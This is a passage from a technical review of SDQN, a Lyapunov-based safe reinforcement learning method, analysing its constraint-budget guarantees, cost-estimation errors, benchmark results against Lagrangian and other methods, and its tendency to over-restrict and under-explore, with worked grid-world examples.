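$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t d(x_t)\Big] \le d_0 + \delta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[T],$$

where 𝔼_π[T] is the expected episode length under the new policy. With 100 steps per episode, an excess of 0.01 at each state can add one whole contact to a budget of 5.

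**SDQN needs a feasible policy to start from.** The guarantee of consistent feasibility doesn't apply if the first policy is over budget, like that of the randomly wandering vehicle described earlier. Chow and colleagues suggest starting from the policy with the lowest possible constraint cost. This policy is easy to compute when the transition probabilities are known, but a learning agent would have to discover it and would hit obstacles while doing so. Those collisions would happen before SDQN begins, so a count that starts with SDQN's first episode would miss them. The requirement is reasonable for some machines, which come with a cautious controller that has already been tested. Kushwaha and Biron list safe exploration without such a starting point as an open problem, particularly for real robots.

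SDQN can exceed its budget if it underestimates the cost of the reference policy, because it calculates its allowance from that estimate. Suppose the budget is 5 and the policy's real cost is also 5, but the network estimates 3. The allowance should be zero, but SDQN sets it at (5 − 3) / 100 = 0.02 per step. If the next policy uses the full allowance over 100 steps, its real cost is 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7. If the network's estimate is still 2 too low, it puts the new policy's cost at 5, and the allowance drops to zero. Training then continues at 40% over budget, although the policy's estimated cost exactly meets the budget. Underestimating the episode length has a similar effect, because SDQN divides the unspent budget by too few steps.

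The designer could catch this error by averaging the constraint costs of recent episodes, which the agent already records, but SDQN's pseudocode doesn't include this check. The check would work well for frequent, minor contacts, but a few hundred episodes would probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10,000.

Related algorithms often underestimate costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the costs estimated by two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several environments. One cause is that an algorithm looking for the lowest cost tends to pick estimates that are low by mistake. If two actions both cost 3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the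 lower of the two estimates averages only 2.5.

Other work reports the problem in *off-policy* methods, which, like SDQN, learn from stored transitions that may come from older policies. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in the cost estimate led Lagrangian methods of this type to underestimate cost significantly and break the constraint. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still describes this as a weakness of most such methods.

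These findings don't transfer directly to SDQN, because its target for Q_D averages over the current policy's actions instead of taking the lowest estimate, which removes that source of bias. But SDQN has another. In the earlier example, the shortcut's Lyapunov value was 1.5 against 1.0 for the long way round, and an allowance of 0.02 limited the shortcut to a probability of 0.02 / 0.5 = 4%. If the network estimates the shortcut's value at 1.1, the limit rises to 0.02 / 0.1 = 20%. An equal error in the other direction, to 1.9, lowers the limit only to 2.2%. When both errors are equally likely, the agent takes the shortcut 11% of the time on average, and the true Lyapunov value rises by nearly three times the allowance. SDQN can therefore take too much risk even when the network's estimates are right on average. More experience of the shortcut should correct the low estimate, but only after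 the extra contacts have happened.

Both groups propose making the cost estimate more pessimistic. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add extra cost near them. Wu and colleagues make the policy more conservative where the cost estimate is uncertain, and acknowledge that this can reduce the reward. In SDQN, however, overestimating the cost makes the agent more cautious than the budget requires.

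**Distillation error.** Even if all the estimates are correct, the agent acts on the policy network's probabilities, which only approximate the solutions of the linear programme. In the earlier example, a small distillation error put the average Lyapunov value 0.03 over its limit. The same excess at every state could add 0.03 × 100 = 3 contacts to the episode, raising the total to 8. States outside the training batch are a further risk because the algorithm hasn't solved the programme there and the network has to generalise. Jeddi and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. With little computation, the agent could check the network's probabilities against the limit before each move and use the reference policy if they fail, but the pseudocode doesn't do this either.

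SDQN explores only through its own action probabilities, but a programmer who adapts an ordinary DQN might leave ε-greedy exploration switched on, and the guarantee does not cover those random moves. If 10% of moves are random and 30% of the terrain is obstacles, about 3% of all moves will be random moves onto an obstacle. Over 100 steps that makes about three contacts, more than half of the budget, before counting contacts that result from the policy's own choices. Q_D would not include the random contacts, because its target averages over the policy's probabilities and leaves out random moves added afterwards. Q_D can account for the grid's slips, because they are part of how the vehicle moves and so affect the recorded transitions. The proof can cover random exploration if the linear programme applies its limit to the mixture of policy and random moves, provided that the budget is large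 enough for the random moves.

**Harm that the constraint cost does not record.** This failure would remain even with the exact methods. If the vehicle's sensor misses one contact in five, a recorded average of 5 means a true average of 5 / 0.8 = 6.25. Leaving out a type of harm is worse, because the agent can then cause any amount of it without using its budget. For example, if hitting an obstacle has a constraint cost of 1 and crossing a flower bed has a constraint cost of 0, the agent can save its budget by driving through the flower beds. The grid's constraint cost also doesn't measure severity, so a scrape and a head-on collision both count as 1.

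### When the average is the right target

Chow and colleagues defend budgets for the whole episode by arguing that in many applications, such as robot motion planning and resource allocation, it is more natural to define safety over the whole trajectory than for each action. One of their examples is system maintenance, where a system can tolerate a certain expected number of visits to a hazardous region. Similarly, a machine can tolerate some wear as long as the total stays low enough, and a rule that banned every damaging step would stop it from working.

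The average is a suitable measure for an operator who pays the total cost of many episodes. Over 100,000 independent episodes, the policy that spends 2.5% of its episodes entirely on obstacles would make 500,000 contacts on average, with a standard deviation of only about 2% of that total. If each contact costs the same small amount to repair, the operator can budget for the total and has no reason to prefer a policy that makes five contacts in every episode. A stricter standard would reduce performance to make the number of contacts per episode more consistent, which this operator doesn't need.

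The argument fails when the harm can't be repaired or falls on someone who takes part in only one episode. A passenger in one of the terrible 2.5% of episodes gains nothing from the rest, and an operator with a single vehicle may lose it long before the average stabilizes. A reachability constraint with a very small limit is closer to what they need, although it still permits some risk in every episode.

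The average is also a poor target when damage grows faster than the number of contacts. In that case, the designer can keep the CMDP but change its costs, by adding the number of contacts so far to the state and assigning a cost of 1 to the first contact, 2 to the second and so on. Five contacts then have a total cost of 15, and 200 contacts have a total cost of 20,100. With a budget of 15, the policy with five contacts per episode is still feasible, but the policy with 2.5% terrible episodes is not, because its average cost is about 500. The larger state, however, gives the networks more to learn.

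## How has SDQN done as a comparison baseline?

The evidence for SDQN's safety has to come from experiments, and the results are mixed. SDQN did better than a tuned Lagrangian method in the original tests. When Jeddi and colleagues compared SDQN with their own method, SDQN met its budget only at the end of training. In a 2023 comparison, a Lyapunov method earned a high reward but far exceeded its budget, though that method may not have been SDQN.

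### The original test

Chow and colleagues trained SDQN on four versions of their standard 25-by-25 grid task. The network received either the vehicle's position or a colour image of the whole map, and the budget was either 1 or 5 obstacle contacts per episode. Each run started from a randomised policy, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

The comparison included a plain DQN, which ignores the constraint, and the Lagrangian method. Chow and colleagues chose the Lagrangian weight λ by an extensive grid search, trying many values and keeping the best.

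The results appear as learning curves, without a table of figures. SDQN reached good returns, in some cases similar to those of the plain DQN, and every policy after the first safe one stayed within budget. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns, was more likely to exceed the budget during training and depended heavily on its initial conditions. With position input and a budget of 5, it failed to stay safe throughout training. A version that learned λ during training did about as badly or worse.

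SDQN could closely match a plain DQN's return while driving much further, because the return mostly measures how often the vehicle arrives. The destination is 24 to 48 moves from the start. If it is 24 moves away, the shortest route has a return of 1000 − 24 = 976, and a route twice as long has a return of 952, which is only 2.5% lower. An agent that takes the shortest route but fails to arrive in 5% of its 100-step episodes averages about 922.

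The average over 20 runs can also hide an unsafe run. If 19 runs have a constraint cost of 4 and one has a cost of 20, the average is 4.8, which is within the budget of 5.

The grid search improves the Lagrangian method's results, but each value of λ needs its own training run, and the curves for the chosen value leave out the collisions from the other runs. In a simulator, the extra runs only take computing time, but on a real vehicle those collisions would count in SDQN's favour, because SDQN calculates its limits from the budget and doesn't need to search for λ.

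### Static and moving obstacles

Jeddi and colleagues copied most of this set-up for their first test, including the network sizes, learning rate, batch size, update schedule and both budgets. They added a fifth action that lets the vehicle stay where it is. They compared SDQN with their own method and with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, two algorithms that adjust a policy network directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values.

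The method compared with SDQN also contains SDQN. It adds a Transformer, which gives the agent a memory of the episode so far, and a group of networks that estimate the probability of breaking the constraint. The agent uses those estimates to choose its actions. The comparison therefore tests what these additions contribute more than how well the Lyapunov approach does against a rival.

Jeddi and colleagues varied the obstacle density, using image input and a budget of 5. SDQN got far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian but less than the new method, whose advantage was clearest at densities above 30%. TRPO-Lagrangian never found a feasible policy. In the training curves for both budgets and both kinds of input, SDQN reached a safe policy only at the end of training, while the new method met the constraint from the first episodes.

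These verdicts are harder to trust because Jeddi and colleagues describe PPO-Lagrangian differently in the two comparisons without explaining why. In the first, they describe it as within budget at almost all densities. In the second, which includes the same kind of input and the same budget, they describe it as unable to reach a safe policy.

The second test used a 16-by-16 grid with eight obstacles, each moving to a random neighbouring cell at every step. The agent saw only a 5-by-8 window, or 40 of the 256 cells, and the budget was 10 contacts. SDQN again became safe only at the end of training, and the Lagrangian methods never did.

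SDQN is at a disadvantage in this task because it has no memory of an obstacle that has just left the window, even though the obstacle may still be one step away. This has little to do with its Lyapunov function. The theory behind SDQN also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which isn't true here. A fairer baseline would have been SDQN with the same Transformer but without the new way of choosing actions.

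The budget is also surprisingly generous. If the eight obstacles are spread evenly over 256 cells, an agent that ignores them will share a cell with one about once every 32 steps, so it would take about 320 steps to reach ten contacts. If a method exceeded the budget, its episodes must have been long, the obstacles must have been concentrated along its route, or contacts must have been counted in some other way. Jeddi and colleagues give no episode length for this task, so it is hard to judge how demanding the constraint was.

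### Safe once safe, or safe only at the end?

The two accounts of SDQN can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Chow and colleagues describe SDQN only from its first safe policy onward, so their observation leaves out the time SDQN takes to find that policy.

Suppose SDQN trains for 10,000 episodes with a budget of 5 contacts per episode. It averages 12 contacts per episode for the first 8,000 episodes and 4 for the last 2,000. Once it finds a safe policy, it never loses it, as Chow and colleagues observed. Someone in Jeddi and colleagues' position would report that it is also over budget for 80% of its training. It makes 8,000 × 12 + 2,000 × 4 = 104,000 contacts in total, about twice the 50,000 that the budget allows.

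Averaging over runs can make SDQN look unsafe for longer than it is in a typical run. If half the runs have come down to 2 contacts per episode and the other half are still at 20, the average is 11, well above a budget of 5, although half the agents are within it. Jeddi and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

SDQN's early violations are most likely due to its starting policy, which Jeddi and colleagues don't specify. If that policy was infeasible, the guarantee of consistent feasibility never applied, and we would expect early violations from the theory. The result is still useful to anyone who has no safe controller to begin with, but it isn't evidence about how SDQN behaves from a safe start, the case it was designed for.

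A real contradiction would require a run in which SDQN fell below its budget and later exceeded it. Neither paper counts such runs. Chow and colleagues report seeing none, but their only evidence is a set of averaged curves.

### The 2023 result and the algorithm behind it

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang and colleagues ran a Lyapunov method on a smaller grid of 8 by 8 cells, 18 of which are pits. The agent starts in one bottom corner and has to reach the other, seven moves away. It earns 100 for arriving and loses 1 per step, and 5% of its actions are random. Each visit to a pit has a constraint cost between 1 and 1.5, and the budget is an average of 2 per episode. The short route has a high constraint cost, so the agent has to explore enough to find a much longer safe one.

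Over five runs, the Lyapunov method earned the most reward of the constrained methods, but its constraint cost was more than twice the budget. If the constraint cost of a pit visit averages 1.25, a total above 4 means more than three visits per episode, while the budget allows 1.6. BVF, another existing method, also exceeded the budget. The paper's own two methods, which include the constraint cost so far in the state, met the budget after 1,000 episodes.

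The Lyapunov method's high reward shouldn't count in its favour, because an unconstrained DQN earned even more on the same grid. An agent that ignores part of its constraint has an easier task, so ranking by reward makes sense only among methods that stay within the budget.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this result to errors in the estimates of future cost, which SDQN and similar methods use to set their limit at each step. This is plausible, since underestimating the cost can keep a policy over budget. But they don't compare the estimated costs with the true ones, and a poor starting policy or an implementation mistake could have produced the same result.

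It's also unclear which algorithm they ran. They cite the 2018 paper for the grid world, but for the Lyapunov method they cite the 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues. The algorithms in that paper adjust the policy directly instead of using SDQN's value-based approach, and they are designed for continuous actions, such as the force on a motor. Jiang's grid has four discrete moves, which would suit SDQN better, though some of the 2019 algorithms could also run on it with modifications. The listed settings, such as three hidden layers of 64 units, apply to every method, so they don't show which algorithm was used. The result is evidence about Lyapunov methods with learned costs, but it can't be taken as a score for SDQN.

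### How much of the safety comes from backtracking?

In their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues also add a safeguard that SDQN lacks, an update that lowers the constraint cost, because network errors can push a policy over budget. When used as a recovery rule, this update is known as *backtracking*. If a policy turns out to be unsafe, the algorithm trains only to reduce constraint cost until the policy is safe again.

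Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, tested how far a simple rule alone could explain the safety of SDDPG, a continuous-control successor to SDQN. The rule is to maximise reward when the latest policy is within budget and minimise constraint cost when it isn't. Their algorithm, BACKTRACK, applies this rule without a Lyapunov function.

The comparison of the two methods used 12 tasks from Safety Gym, an OpenAI benchmark introduced by Ray and colleagues. In these tasks, simulated robots drive to a series of goals or push a box to them while avoiding hazards. Each method trained for 20 million steps with a budget of 25, and the results are averages over three runs. The table shows the eight tasks with wheeled or sliding robots. "Over budget" is the share of policies during training that exceeded the budget, and the return is a percentage of unconstrained PPO's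 return.

| Task | SDDPG over budget | BACKTRACK over budget | SDDPG return | BACKTRACK return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 78% | 85% | 45% | 67% |
| PointGoal2 | 98% | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| PointPush1 | 12% | 19% | 59% | 53% |
| PointPush2 | 36% | 77% | 22% | 41% |
| CarGoal1 | 54% | 79% | 10% | 50% |
| CarGoal2 | 68% | 84% | 21% | 16% |
| CarPush1 | 26% | 23% | 43% | 87% |
| CarPush2 | 23% | 79% | 37% | 40% |

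The other four tasks use a four-legged robot. SDDPG never went over budget on them, but this isn't much of an achievement, because none of the constrained methods learned those tasks well.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that the recovery rule is enough to explain how SDDPG performs, but their figures support a weaker claim. SDDPG exceeded the budget less often than BACKTRACK on six of the eight tasks, and by a wide margin on PointPush2 and CarPush2. On average across the eight tasks, SDDPG was over budget 49% of the time, compared with 68% for BACKTRACK. BACKTRACK had the higher return on six tasks. The Lyapunov limits therefore seem to make training somewhat safer but lower its reward, although three runs per task are too few to be sure about the smaller differences.

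The count of recovery steps is more damaging to SDDPG. In the first 400 policy updates, SDDPG often backtracked about as many times as the algorithm whose only protection was backtracking. If the Lyapunov limits had kept each new policy within budget, SDDPG would rarely have needed to recover. On these tasks, it was safe largely because it detected and corrected violations after the harm had happened.

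SDQN's pseudocode has no backtracking rule. The closest thing is the negative allowance described earlier, which arises only when the estimated cost is over budget and may be impossible to satisfy. SDQN therefore has less protection against its own errors than the algorithm that Sikchi and colleagues tested.

Two of their other findings probably apply to SDQN too. First, SDDPG trains a network to copy the corrected policy (distillation), much as SDQN does, and Sikchi and colleagues report that errors in the copy led to frequent violations. Second, in a small test problem, SDDPG's violations rose quickly as the number of samples for estimating the constraint cost fell. The agent in this problem makes ten moves on a plane, and its reward and constraint cost both equal its distance from the start, so it constantly pushes against the limit. The new method, which adds a penalty that grows as the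 policy nears its limit, did better. SDQN keeps no safety margin, because its linear programme uses the full allowance whenever that improves task performance.

### SDQN and current benchmarks

Safety Gym's tasks suit SDDPG better than SDQN because their actions are continuous, while SDQN chooses from a finite list. In their 2018 paper, Chow and colleagues outlined a version for continuous actions that approximates each Q-function by a quadratic function around one action, but they reported no experiment with it. A year later, the same group wrote that applying these value-based algorithms to continuous actions was not straightforward.

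A user could instead divide each control into steps. With two controls and five settings for each, SDQN would choose from 25 actions, which is manageable. With ten controls, it would choose from nearly 10 million, and its networks would have to return a value for each one.

No test that clearly used SDQN is more recent than 2021, so these tests don't show whether researchers still run it in 2026 or whether any current suite of safe-learning algorithms includes it. The "SafeDQN" that Girstl and colleagues ran in 2026 is the Lagrangian network described earlier, not SDQN. Research has also moved toward methods that combine Lyapunov functions with barrier functions, which mark out a region that the system must not leave. Kushwaha and Biron find that this has been the most active area since 2022. They say it is still an open problem whether the guarantees of methods based on Lyapunov functions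 alone remain valid when networks approximate the functions, a problem SDQN has had since 2018.

### What a fair comparison must report

The four sets of experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the result.

| Test | Starting policy | Budget | Runs | Record of violations in training | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Randomised | 1 and 5 | 20 | Curves | Original |
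| Jeddi and colleagues | Not stated | 1, 5 and 10 | Not stated | Curves | Not stated |
| Jiang and colleagues | Not stated | 2 | 5 | Curves | Not stated |
| Sikchi and colleagues | Same pretrained policy for all constrained methods | 25 | 3 | Share of policies over budget | Their own version of SDDPG |

The starting policy alone can change a method's results. Sikchi and colleagues started every constrained method from the same policy, trained only to minimise constraint cost. Their results for CPO, an established constrained method, differed significantly from those of Ray and colleagues. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the safe start, but they also admit that this kind of pretraining may violate the constraint, and any such violations should be included in the total.

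A report on SDQN should give both the share of policies over budget during training and the total constraint cost. With a budget of 25, costs of 26 and 250 count the same in the share. The total reflects the difference, but it can hide a short, very dangerous period in a long safe run. The report should also give the episode in which each run first came within budget and the number of times it later went over, which would settle the disagreement between Chow and Jeddi. The final policy needs a separate test on new episodes, because a policy that is safe at the end may have done a great deal of harm during training.

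A budget is a useful test only if it lies between the lowest constraint cost that any policy can achieve and the constraint cost of an agent that ignores the constraint. If the budget is below that minimum, every method will fail. This may be the case in PointGoal2, where Sikchi and colleagues couldn't obtain a safe policy even by training on constraint cost alone.

The number of runs matters most for failures that happen only occasionally. If an algorithm ends up unsafe in one run out of five, a test with three runs has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of missing the problem, while a test with 20 runs has about a 1% chance. Readers also need the result of each run, since an average can hide a failed run.

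Finally, researchers who report a comparison should state whose code they used. Sikchi and colleagues reported that they had to write their own SDDPG because the original implementation was unavailable. With SDQN the risk of an accidental difference is high, because its pseudocode and its published experiments use different update schedules. The task is also ambiguous, because Chow and colleagues place the destination at random along one edge but don't say whether it moves between episodes. If it does, an agent that receives only its own position can't know where to go. Anyone who writes a new version of SDQN should first check that it reproduces the published curves on the original grid, because a poor score may otherwise reflect a fault in the new code.

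## When does SDQN forbid actions that the budget would allow?

SDQN's decision rule is over-restrictive when it forbids an action, or limits it to a small probability, even though the budget would let the agent take it every time. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* attributes overly aggressive or overly conservative step-by-step limits to estimates of past and future cost. Estimates can cause both problems, but SDQN's rule can also be too conservative when every cost estimate is exact, so SDQN can earn a low return even if the code is correct.

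### A shortcut that the budget allows

Suppose a vehicle starts at a fork. The safe route takes 50 steps and has no obstacles. The shortcut takes 10 steps, and its first cell is an obstacle with a constraint cost of 1. The vehicle never slips and can't switch routes after the fork. The budget is 1, so always taking the shortcut is feasible and is the best policy. This example and its arithmetic are not in the paper by Chow and colleagues, but they follow from its formulas.

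The safe route is the first reference policy. It leaves the whole budget unspent, so the constant allowance is 1 / 50 = 0.02 per step. The Lyapunov values at the fork are

$$Q_L(\text{safe}) = 0 + 0.02 \times 50 = 1.0, \qquad Q_L(\text{shortcut}) = 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.2.$$

The vehicle can take the shortcut with probability p only if (1.2 − 1.0) × p ≤ 0.02, so p can be at most 0.1. After the first update, the vehicle takes the shortcut in one episode out of ten and uses a tenth of its budget.

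This policy then becomes the reference policy. For any current p, the unspent budget is 1 − p and the expected episode length is 50 − 40p, so

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-p}{50-40p}, \qquad Q_L(\text{shortcut}) - Q_L(\text{safe}) = 1 - 40\varepsilon = \frac{10}{50-40p}.$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the largest permitted increase in p, which is (1 − p) / 10. Each update therefore closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after k updates

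$$p_k = 1 - 0.9^k.$$

The probability is 41% after 5 updates and 65% after 10. It passes 90% at the 22nd update and 99% at the 44th, but never reaches 100%. In the learning experiments, Chow and colleagues replaced the reference policy every 50 episodes. At that rate, 22 updates would take 1,100 episodes.

The delay comes from sharing the allowance equally among the steps. Every step gets 0.02, but the vehicle has a choice only at the fork, so the rest of the allowance goes unused. A Lyapunov function that put the whole allowance of 1 at the fork would also be valid, and it would permit the shortcut at once. But to choose that function, the designer would have to know in advance where the allowance would be useful.

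The rule is even stricter for an agent that must commit to one action in each state, as in the version that Sikchi and colleagues use. The new action's Lyapunov value may then exceed the old one's by at most the allowance. The shortcut's value is 0.2 higher, ten times the allowance, so the vehicle keeps to the safe route. Since the policy doesn't change, neither does the allowance, and the vehicle never takes the shortcut. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, an agent can often make a small change instead, but at a fork it can only take one route or the other.

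### What makes the rule tighter

The unspent budget strongly affects the largest increase per update, which becomes (d₀ − p) / (50 − 40d₀) for a budget d₀ below 1.25.

| Budget | Highest feasible probability of the shortcut | Probability after one update | Updates needed to reach 90% of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.7% | 68 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 22 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 60% | 2 |
| 1.22 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

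A budget of 1.22 removes the restriction completely, although the best policy still has a constraint cost of only 1. A designer who sets the budget to exactly the best policy's constraint cost will therefore wait much longer for that policy than one who leaves a margin.

Long episodes also tighten the rule. If the two routes join and the vehicle must drive another 90 steps on an empty road, those steps get a share of the allowance even though nothing dangerous can happen there. After the first update, the vehicle may take the shortcut with a probability of only 1%, and reaching 90% takes 230 updates. Lengthening only the safe route makes no difference, because the shortcut then saves more steps, which offsets the smaller allowance per step.

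How much SDQN permits also depends on the details of the formula. If the programmer divides the budget by a maximum length of 200 steps instead of the expected length, the first update permits 0.6%, and reaching 90% takes about 420 updates. Sikchi and colleagues show that in the discounted version, a constant allowance adds the same amount to every action's Lyapunov value, so the shortcut gets no credit for saving steps. With a discount factor of 0.98, the first update permits about 2%.

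The last influence is how far the reference policy is from the best one. A vehicle that already takes the shortcut 80% of the time needs only 7 updates to reach 90%. The reference policy also affects how dangerous an action looks, because Q_D assumes that the agent will follow that policy afterwards. Suppose the reference policy would drive over three obstacles on the shortcut when the vehicle could drive over just one. The shortcut's Lyapunov value is then 3.2 instead of 1.2, and the first update lets the vehicle take it with a probability of only 0.9%. The estimate is correct for the reference policy but overstates the danger for an agent that drives better.

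### When the reference policy has spent the whole budget

If the reference policy's expected constraint cost equals the budget, the allowance is zero. The agent can still switch to an action that is no more dangerous than the reference policy's, but it can't take a more dangerous action in one state and offset it with a safer action in another.

Suppose each episode has two crossings. At the first, the safe route takes 10 steps and the shortcut takes 5. At the second, they take 50 and 10. Each shortcut causes one obstacle contact, and the budget is one contact. The reference policy always takes the first shortcut and never the second, for a total of 55 steps. The best policy does the reverse and takes only 20.

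SDQN can't get from one policy to the other. At the first crossing, the vehicle could give up its shortcut, but this would add five steps, and the linear programme there minimises task cost without considering that avoiding a contact would let the vehicle save 40 steps later. At the second crossing, taking the shortcut would add a contact, which the zero allowance rules out. The policy therefore stays at 55 steps however many updates follow.

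The same problem occurs if the vehicle starts by always taking the safe route at both crossings. SDQN increases the probability of both shortcuts together until they use up the budget. It settles on taking the valuable shortcut about 63% of the time and the other about 37%, for an average of 33 steps. With the single fork, SDQN is slow to find the best policy, but here it never finds it. This is consistent with the proofs for safe policy iteration, since a policy can remain feasible, never get worse and converge without becoming the best.

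### Two older rules that are stricter

Chow and colleagues compared their exact methods with two older ways of turning a budget into limits at individual states. One is the step-wise rule, which gives every step an equal share of the budget. In the shortcut example, with a maximum of 50 steps, this rule limits the probability of taking the shortcut to 2%. SDQN's first update allows 10%, and later updates raise that limit. The step-wise limit stays at 2% because it doesn't depend on how much of the budget the current policy uses.

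On the standard grid, the rule can even be impossible to satisfy. A slip sends the vehicle to each of its four neighbouring cells with probability 0.0125. If three of them are obstacles, slips alone cause a contact with probability 0.0375, which exceeds the limit of 5 / 200 = 0.025 whatever the vehicle does. When obstacles are placed at random on 30% of the terrain, about 8% of the cells away from the edge have this problem.

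The other rule is the *super-martingale surrogate*, which Chow and colleagues take from a 1998 paper by Gábor and Kalmár. It begins with the larger of two numbers, the budget and the policy's expected constraint cost. At the starting state, this equals the budget exactly when the policy is feasible. Because this quantity is hard to compute directly, the algorithm uses an upper bound V that satisfies

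$$V(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \max\Big\{ d_0,\; d(x) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, V(x') \Big\}.$$

The policy passes if V at the starting state is no higher than d₀. But the formula raises any smaller value to d₀ at every step before the end, so safe steps can't offset a contact. In the shortcut example, V is 1 on the empty cells after the obstacle and 1 + 1 = 2 on the obstacle itself. At the fork it is therefore 1 + p, which exceeds the budget of 1 for any p above zero. Raising the budget to 100 would raise V to 100 + p, so this form of the rule forbids the shortcut at any budget.

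Chow and colleagues tested both rules in planning on the 25-by-25 grid, each with value iteration and with policy iteration. All four algorithms stayed within the budget but barely improved on the starting policy's return, while safe policy iteration achieved good returns at every obstacle density. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the budget as the density rose.

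This is good evidence that the Lyapunov rule is less restrictive than the two older rules, but weaker evidence that it isn't over-restrictive. Every method started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost, which is the most favourable case for safe policy iteration because it leaves as much of the budget unspent as possible. The experiment also compared final policies, which don't show the delay an agent faces while learning. On a larger grid, safe policy iteration ran for 60 rounds, and in the shortcut example 60 updates would bring the probability to 99.8%.

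### Does it matter that SDQN ignores past contacts?

SDQN applies the same limit in a cell whether the vehicle has touched no obstacles so far or ten, so a vehicle that has touched few gets no extra allowance later. When the budget limits the average number of obstacles touched, ignoring this history doesn't lower the best achievable return. Chow and colleagues cite a theorem that if any feasible policy exists, one of the best policies depends only on the current state.

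To see why, let ρ(x, a) be the average number of times per episode that a policy takes action a in state x. The expected task cost and the expected constraint cost depend only on these averages. For any policy with a memory, we can define a memoryless one by

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\rho(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(x,a')}.$$

It takes each action equally often on average, so both costs stay the same.

The argument fails if every episode has to stay within the limit. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove this with a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. An agent can go left, which earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and returns it to the same place, or go right, which ends the episode. If the limit is 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A memoryless agent has to use the same probability of going left every time. Any probability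 above zero could lead to a sixth left, so the agent must always go right and earns nothing.

With an average budget of 5, a memoryless agent can go left with a probability of 5/6. It then goes left five times on average and earns as much as the agent with a memory, but it exceeds 5 units in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, of its episodes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* gives the practical example of an electric car that must not run out of energy before it reaches a charger. The car can't plan for that without tracking how much energy it has already used.

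Castellano and colleagues include the remaining budget in the agent's state and permit an action only if the budget covers the worst outcome that could follow. In the shortcut example, the worst outcome is one contact, so a vehicle with a budget of 1 may take the shortcut from the first episode. Their limit is stricter than SDQN's, but it allows more in this example. On the standard grid, however, an unlucky series of slips could cause more than five contacts on almost any route, so their rule would leave the vehicle with no permitted action.

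Several other methods track how much of the budget has been used, including *Saute RL* (2022), which aims to meet the limit in every episode. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) claims that tracking also helps under average limits. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best policy rather than how easily an agent learns it.

### Is caution the price of safety?

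A defender of SDQN could reply that an agent should be cautious while learning, because its estimates may be wrong. Suppose the shortcut causes three contacts but the network estimates one. An agent that switched to it completely would make three times as many contacts as its budget allows. SDQN's first update would lead to an average of only 0.3, and the vehicle would have time to discover the error.

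Sikchi and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. Their method is more cautious than SDDPG because its penalty grows near the Lyapunov limit. On the eight Safety Gym tasks with wheeled or sliding robots, it was over budget 6% of the time on average, compared with 49% for SDDPG. It also earned a higher average return, 38% of unconstrained PPO's compared with 30% for SDDPG. The two methods differ in other ways too, but extra caution doesn't have to reduce the reward when cost estimates are unreliable.

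Sharing out the budget is also useful when all the costs are known. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) uses a rule that doesn't share it out. At each state, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must be within the budget. At the single fork, this rule permits the shortcut immediately. At the two crossings, if the current policy takes both safe routes, the rule permits both shortcuts in the same update, because it checks each shortcut as if the vehicle will still take the safe route at the other crossing. The new policy then makes two contacts, although the budget is 1.

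To rule this out, Satija and colleagues limit the size of each update. They prove that a feasible policy stays feasible if the update is small enough, although a larger update may also be safe. At the single fork, with a maximum of 50 steps, their condition limits the first increase to 1 / (2 × 50²) = 0.0002. Reaching 90% would take about 11,500 updates, compared with 22 for SDQN. They also acknowledge that their limits are generally stricter than the original budget and that the final policy may not be the best feasible one.

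The reply doesn't work for the single fork with known costs, because the always-shortcut policy is feasible and switching to it immediately would not break any limit. Over the 1,100 episodes that SDQN needs to reach 90%, the vehicle drives about 18,000 extra steps and makes about 450 fewer contacts than the budget permits. A designer who wanted to avoid those contacts should have set a lower budget.

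SDQN also doesn't become less cautious as the evidence improves. The allowance depends on the estimated unspent budget and the expected episode length, and neither reflects how certain the estimates are. A vehicle that has taken the shortcut a thousand times and touched one obstacle each time gets the same allowance as a vehicle with the same cost estimates but little evidence for them.

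## When does SDQN explore too little?

When SDQN limits an action to a small probability, the vehicle collects very little data about that action. If the limit came from a mistaken estimate, there is little data to correct it. This lack of data is *under-exploration*. It matters only because SDQN has to estimate costs, whereas over-restriction can occur even when every cost is known exactly.

### How a false alarm sustains itself

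Take the earlier cell where the reference policy always chooses action a, with a Lyapunov value of 1.0 and an allowance of 0.02. Suppose that a side road also starts there, with 20 further steps and 0.6 further contacts. Its true Lyapunov value is 0.6 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.0, the same as for a, so the vehicle should be free to take it every time. But the constraint-cost network, Q_D, estimates 2.6 contacts instead of 0.6. The error then protects itself:

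1. The side road's estimated Lyapunov value is 3.0, which is 2.0 higher than that of a.
2. The linear programme limits the side road to a probability of 0.02 / 2.0 = 1%.
3. Over 100 visits to the cell, the replay buffer receives about 99 transitions for a and one for the side road.
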